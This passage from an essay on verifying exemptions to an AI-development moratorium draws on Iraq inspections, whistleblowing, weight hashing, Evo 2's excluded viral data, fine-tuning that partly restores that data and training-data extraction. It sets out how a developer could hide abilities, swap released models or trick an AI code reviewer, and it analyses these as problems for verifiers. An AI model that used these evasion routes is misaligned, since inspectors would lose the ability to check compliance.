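Physical evidence also lasts longer. The design of Al Hakam still pointed to its original purpose years later, whereas a prover can replace a model's tokenizer with a short program. It is also harder to check that a model has been destroyed than that a missile has. Iraq claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles when it had destroyed only 83, to hide its own production of missile engines. Inspectors can look for scrap from a missile, but if a prover reports that it deleted a failed model, nobody can show that no copy survives. This is one more reason to treat abandoned runs as declared jobs and to keep their checkpoints until the verifier has examined them.

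UNSCOM also had powers that no rival state is likely to grant. By October 1995 it was monitoring 79 biological sites and had made more than 150 inspections or visits in about six months, mostly without notice. Iraq accepted this under sanctions after losing a war.

### Separate interviews

Inspectors can interview staff to find out whether they know the project they are supposed to be working on. Inspectors could ask a biologist, a data engineer and a manager the same questions in separate rooms at the same time. The best questions are about details that a cover story would probably leave out, such as why the team dropped a dataset in March. The inspectors can then compare the answers with the experiment logs.

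Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by the inspectors, but this would also make it dangerous for the researcher to say anything the government didn't want said. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* reports that Nasir Hindawi, a former head of Iraq's programme, told CNN in 2003 that he had been told to describe Al Hakam as peaceful. The Iraqi government said that Hussein Kamel had ordered technical staff to withhold information. The government had an obvious motive to blame Kamel, a defector, but its statement at least confirms that the staff had such orders.

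When staff may be under pressure, an inspector should give little weight to their reassurances. Contradictions are still useful, because people under pressure can forget what they were told to say. Lie detectors would not solve the problem. The CIA and NSA require polygraph tests for all their personnel, but Scher notes that scientists have not shown that the tests are reliable for screening. At most, a suspicious result could be a reason to look further.

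### Protected whistleblowing

A whistleblower can reveal something that no inspector thought to ask about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective for many kinds of claim, including those about models and development practices. The UN Scientific Advisory Board values whistleblower protection because protected employees can also credibly confirm an honest employer's claims.

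The chance of a report depends on how many people know. If each of n people independently has a probability p of reporting the deception, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 5% for five people, 39% for 50 and 87% for 200. The 1% is invented, and the real figure would be much lower in a country that punishes informers' families. Only a manager and a few data engineers might need to know about undeclared text in the genome run, while the biologists believed the project was honest.

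Scher recommends offering whistleblowers anonymous channels, strong incentives, and asylum that covers their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A cheaper measure would be to have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that the organisation is doing no prohibited work. Scher thinks this would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary, although it would give each signatory a reason to ask questions.

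### Verifying restrictions on AI research

Scher's paper, published in June 2026, addresses a broader problem than declared training runs. The MIRI draft would prohibit some research as well as large runs, because better algorithms could make small runs more powerful. The paper lists 28 methods that could help enforce such a ban: eight for secret projects, twelve for declared organisations, five for monitored chips, and three for stopping dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. It surveys ideas and precedents, with informal rankings and no trials.

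Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find secret projects. For declared organisations, Scher favours automated review of code and of the requests that people send to AI models. Full-time auditors could also work at these organisations, much as regulators have stationed inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Keeping records for inspection would be easier to introduce than full-time auditors but would provide weaker evidence.

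Many of these methods work best while research needs scarce experts. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development, few enough for a verifier to watch or interview the most important ones. Research also needs compute for experiments, but often not much. About half of the innovations behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s or their equivalent to develop, and eight is half the size of the clusters that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Some improvements only show a benefit at larger scales, and testing those would be easier to detect.

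With automated research, a prover depends much less on experts who might defect, change employers or talk to inspectors, because it can copy an AI system as often as it likes. The prover would still need compute, but compute becomes a weaker check if a small hidden cluster can both run the automated researchers and test their ideas. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem, and that once AI systems are capable enough, a secret project will need only compute. Intensive monitoring of AI systems does, however, raise fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people, which helps the verifier.

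A genome run approved under a carve-out could be a large-scale test of a general training method, even if its declared data, objective and scientific use were all genuine. Scher proposes that inspectors review training code on monitored clusters for new methods relevant to frontier AI. This could also stop secret projects from using those clusters to scale up their discoveries. For the genome run, inspectors would have to judge whether a new method was specific to DNA or would work equally well on language.

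### Inspections between rivals

An inspector able to find a hidden purpose is also well placed to steal secrets. Iraq had some grounds to fear this, since US officials told reporters in January 1999 that American spies had worked undercover on the UN inspection teams. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses the risk through managed access, which lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers during a challenge inspection. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern by other means.

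At an AI laboratory, almost all the evidence is on computers, so the rules would need to be different. The host could let inspectors choose a random sample of logs, remove trade secrets under supervision, and provide another way to check whatever it removed. Scher also suggests having an AI system read all the code and report only possible violations. The two sides would have to make sure the system reviewed the right files and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged it.

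The International Atomic Energy Agency already carries out inspections in China alongside two Chinese nuclear bodies, according to *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how treaties might fail. Both bodies sit within ministries led by the Communist Party, which shows that technical verification can work without an independent national regulator. But civil nuclear inspectors deal with materials they can measure, and a private AI company's research plans may be more sensitive.

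Shih and colleagues' November 2026 study draws on past cooperation to explore what Chinese and American verification of AI could achieve and its limits. They treat oversight as one of three complementary approaches, alongside technical proofs and monitoring built into infrastructure. They also want the two countries to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. For a training run's purpose, this could mean replacing "for medical research" with a list of permitted data, evaluation tasks, users and forms of release.

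Official talks between the US and China have not gone nearly as far as inspections. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to continue discussing AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

### Cover stories and changing aims

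Records and interviews can show that a run has a plausible scientific purpose, but they can't rule out other purposes. A state can fund a real genome institute, hire respected biologists, publish sound papers, and also use the institute's model for something else. Every record in the table above would then be genuine. Iraq did something similar when it took over a foot-and-mouth disease facility at Daura for biological weapons work while the plant continued to make vaccines.

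The purpose of an honest project can also change. A genome team may find a new use for its model halfway through a run, or a company may buy the laboratory and cancel its medical work. A developer that plans to add English later, as Hugging Face allowed for with Carbon-3B, might truthfully declare a DNA-only run while intending to make the model more general.

A carve-out could approve specific uses and require a new declaration before the developer adds data, changes the objective or gives the weights to someone else. Iraq had to update its declarations every six months, and a fixed schedule would also help with AI because staff would have to confirm regularly that the old description was still true. The rules should make it easy to report an honest change, or developers will have a reason to hide it. None of these measures would affect copies of the weights that are already outside the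 developer's control.

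## Publishing the weights

A carve-out could also require developers to publish the weights of every exempt model. Anyone, including a rival state, could then test the model on their own computers without relying on an inspectorate or asking the developer for access.

The closest published proposal appears to be the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan*. It supplements a larger proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) covered on 9 July. The plan would open nearly all frontier AI research to the public, including code and experiments, but keep the weights inside secure data centres. Several of its arguments for openness also apply to publishing the weights of narrow models.

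### Why many testers help

One argument for publishing the weights is that a cheating developer can't predict which analyses the public will run. According to the plan, outwitting a small group of overstretched government auditors would probably be much easier. Testers who download the weights can also keep their tests secret, whereas a developer that offers a model only through a website sees every query and could answer suspicious ones differently.

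If each of 50 teams has an independent 5% chance of finding a hidden ability, there is about a 92% chance that at least one does. The real figure would be lower, because teams tend to reuse the same public tests. If each team also has a 1% chance of wrongly accusing an honest developer, there is a 39% chance of at least one false accusation. But everyone has the same weights, so other teams can repeat the test and correct the mistake.

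Testing can also continue for years, and the developer can't alter other people's copies. For example, *ViroBench* (2026) tested eight versions of the Evo genome models on viral sequences about 15 months after Evo 2's release. A prover would therefore have to hide an undeclared ability from testing methods developed after release.

Publication also reduces what a prover gains from hiding a general ability in a narrow model, because its competitors get the same weights. *AI 2040 Plan A* argues that companies would have less reason to race for new algorithms if their rivals could see them immediately. A commenter objects that this neglects the advantage of moving first. The objection is stronger for a hidden ability, because a prover that knows how to unlock it could use it alone until somebody else finds it.

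Under a moratorium, publishing a falsely declared model could make the violation much worse, because anyone could then download the forbidden model. Inspectors should therefore test an exempt model before its release and treat testing by the public as a second check.

### Matching the released file to the run

Published weights don't come with a reliable record of the data that produced them. Testers can look for undeclared text or hidden abilities, but publishing the weights doesn't make a clean result stronger evidence. Donaghy and colleagues note that some biases in open-weight models are difficult or impossible to detect until someone analyses the relevant subject.

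The prover could also publish a clean model and keep the one that the run produced. To rule this out, the inspectors can hash the final weights when the monitored run ends and publish the result. Anyone who downloads the released file can then hash it and compare the two values. Matching values also show that the prover hasn't given different versions to different people.

Developers usually change the checkpoint file before release, and each change produces a different hash. They remove the optimizer's averages, may round the weights to fewer digits, and often split a large model into several files. The inspectors should therefore hash the weights separately from the rest of the checkpoint and agree in advance on a program that converts them to the release format. They can then run this program on the original weights and publish the hash of the result.

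If the hashes match, the released model is the one that the monitored run produced. But they would also match if the developer had added 90 billion tokens of English to the training data, started from a language model, or rewarded the model for writing software. A match also can't rule out a second model, or a version that the developer fine-tuned after the run ended. And if nobody outside the developer's organisation watched the run finish, the developer can publish the hash of any file.

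Baker and colleagues write that much of the challenge in verifying compliance with AI rules is identifying which models, code and data a developer really used, so that others can test them. The hash solves this problem for the finished model, but not for the code and data.

### Three degrees of release

Developers can release much more than the weights. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) calls for truly open-source models for science and society. The table compares three existing releases.

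| Model | What outsiders can obtain | What they still can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Code for running the model, and weights on request for non-commercial use | How Google DeepMind trained it |
| Evo 2 | Weights, training code and data | Whether that code and data produced those exact weights |
| Open-1B | Weights, code, data, saved checkpoints and a hash for every step | Whether other models exist, and any step that nobody has replayed |

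When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, researchers could use it only through a web server. The company said this restriction balanced research access with commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Scientists complained that they couldn't reproduce the work. The company later released the code and gave academics access to the weights.

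Access to AlphaFold 3's weights is still restricted. Google DeepMind's request form, *AlphaFold 3*, limits them to non-commercial use and requires each user to get them directly from Google, which can refuse any request. According to the University of Hong Kong's user guide, also titled *AlphaFold 3*, each user there must request a personal copy. Government bodies count as non-commercial, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*, so an inspectorate might qualify.

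A developer that chooses its testers could turn away those most suspicious of it. Some terms of use exclude whole countries. Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, for a model that predicts the effects of DNA sequences, bar residents of countries under a US embargo. A carve-out that relied on public testing would have to forbid such exclusions and guarantee testers the right to publish their results.

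Evo 2 is much more open. Brixi and colleagues released it in February 2025 with its training code and dataset, OpenGenome2, under an open-source licence. The peer-reviewed paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, appeared online in *Nature* on 4 March 2026. Outsiders can inspect the training data, search it for sequences that should be absent, and use it to train small comparison models.

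Testers can't easily confirm that Brixi and colleagues trained Evo 2 on this dataset and nothing else. OpenGenome2 contains more than 8.8 trillion DNA letters, but the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 trained on only 2.4 trillion tokens, and the dataset alone doesn't show which ones. To repeat the training of the 40-billion-parameter version, a tester would need an exemption under the MIRI draft too. Even then, rounding would make the new weights differ slightly from the published ones.

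Testers can check individual training steps of Open-1B exactly, but training a model so that this is possible is much slower. A carve-out could require this level of release for small models now, but probably not yet for models as large as Evo 2.

### What outsiders learned from Evo 2

Evo 2 is a useful test case because its developers, Brixi and colleagues, said that for safety reasons they had excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They reported that the model predicted such genomes badly and that its scores for mutations in human viruses did not correlate with the measured effects.

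Outsiders could check this. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested the released 7-billion-parameter version on 16 sets of laboratory measurements. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.034 with the measurements, where zero means no relationship and one means a perfect match.

One would expect this result if the developers excluded the data. It doesn't prove that they excluded every such genome, because a small number might make no measurable difference. A dishonest developer could also have trained the model on these genomes and then suppressed what it had learned. Searching the released dataset can confirm only that the declared data contain no such genomes.

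Outsiders can also download the public dataset and correct each other's claims about it. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) used viruses missing from OpenGenome2 to test Evo 2 on unfamiliar sequences, but wrongly stated that the dataset contains no viral genomes. OpenGenome2 includes many bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria.

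The exclusion was only partly durable. Wei and colleagues found that further training restored some of the missing ability, though this carried over less well to more distantly related viruses. The released model's activations also already contained some relevant information. Wei and colleagues describe the resulting abilities as modest and not readily exploitable, and tested only one model.

This recovery does not prove that the developers lied. Viruses share many biological patterns with the organisms in the training data, so a model could learn something about them without training on their genomes. To tell whether the model was trained on viral genomes, the verifier would need to compare it with a control model trained only on the declared data.

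Filtering seems to have lasted better in some language models. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its filtered models resisted more fine-tuning than earlier studies of such safeguards had tried. A carve-out still can't assume that a model will remain incapable of something just because the developer left out the relevant data, especially after release, when anyone can train the model further.

### Recovering the training data

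Outsiders have also recovered pieces of Evo 2's training data from the model. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter version short stretches of DNA from bacteriophages and plasmids (small DNA molecules found mostly in bacteria). For each stretch, they generated up to 30 continuations of 5,000 letters and looked for groups that were nearly identical. If the model repeatedly produces the same long sequence, it may have memorized that sequence.

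Mao and colleagues found 888 such groups, of which 85 matched at least 500 letters of the training data almost exactly. They then removed repetitive sequences and those that matched more than one record, which left 22 cases. Related organisms share long stretches of DNA, so the model could have produced some of these without memorizing them. When they excluded cases with a 99% identical sequence in the collection that supplied their prompts, 11 remained. Lowering the threshold to 98% left four.

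The confirmed matches are evidence that the model trained on at least part of the released dataset. A verifier could try the same method to look for undeclared data by searching other databases for long sequences the model repeats. A match would be a reason to investigate, but the verifier would first have to rule out that the model learned the sequence from a related one in the declared data. Finding no matches would be only weak evidence that the model didn't train on undeclared data, since the method recovers a tiny part of the training data.

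### What publication costs

The same experiment shows why publishing a medical model's weights could be harmful. OpenGenome2 came from public sources, but a model trained on hospital records might reproduce parts of a patient's genome or scan. Removing names might not be enough, since a genome can identify a person. The developer can test for such leaks before release, but attackers can keep trying new methods afterwards.

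Developers also can't recall a model once others have copied it. By March 2026, people had downloaded the Evo 2 models from Hugging Face more than 100,000 times, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*. If someone discovered a serious danger now, the institute could remove its own files but not the copies others downloaded. Some biological models could help people cause serious harm, and for those models this risk may outweigh the value of public testing.

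Microsoft (2026) argues in a letter supporting open-weight models that openness may make AI safer, because a broad community can find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. This argument is strongest when people can fix what they find. But if a developer published the weights of a dangerous biological model, those weights would remain available even if the developer later published a safer version.

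Companies would also lose exclusive use of models that may have cost them millions to train. Isomorphic Labs, for example, uses AlphaFold 3 to discover drugs. If a carve-out required publication, some companies might not develop such models. Publishing the training code could also spread methods that work for general models, which a moratorium may be meant to prevent.

### Deposit, supervised access and delayed release

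A developer could instead deposit the weights with an inspectorate, which could already request them under the MIRI draft. *Article IV* of a similar draft treaty requires the inspectorate to keep information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation. The inspectorate could retest the stored model as methods improve, which is also one of the main advantages of publication. But other states would have to trust the inspectorate's staff, skill and security, and far fewer testers would examine the model.

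Supervised access lets more people run tests without receiving the weights. Under the AI 2040 plan, members of the public could buy computing time inside the secure data centres and experiment on saved checkpoints. The operator would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte per second and publish a copy of it.

That limit is much too loose for narrow models. The 40-billion-parameter genome model takes up about 80 gigabytes, so someone who controlled the whole connection could copy it out in about 22 hours. GraphCast, with 37 million parameters, would take little more than a minute. A supervised site for models this small should release only short results, such as a test score, and only after someone has checked them.

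Testers at a supervised site also have to trust that the operator loaded the right model. The hash from the end of the run helps only if they can trust the computer that checks it. They can run fine-tuning tests if the rules allow it, but the operator can then see which abilities they are looking for, which a rival state may not want to reveal.

Delayed release gives experts time to test a model and prepare defences before everyone can obtain it. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings recommend this for biological models with worrying abilities in *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026). They cite Anthropic, which first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to about 50 partners so they could find and fix software flaws. A US executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government access to some models for up to 30 days before release, but Trump and colleagues think biological risks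 may take longer to assess. They would end the delay when evaluators have completed agreed work, such as an audit or an update to the screening of DNA orders.

They also warn that a company could use the delay to protect its commercial position. Under a carve-out, the prover can already use the model during the delay, before the public evidence is available. The inspectors should therefore publish the final hash at the start of the delay, so that the prover can't replace the model before releasing it.

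The best choice depends on the model. Publishing a weather model trained on ERA5 would reveal no patient data and probably create little danger, so a carve-out could reasonably require publication. For a model trained on hospital scans, depositing the weights and allowing supervised testing would be safer. A large genome model might need a long delay before publication, and the inspectorate should be able to refuse publication if it finds a serious hazard in testing.
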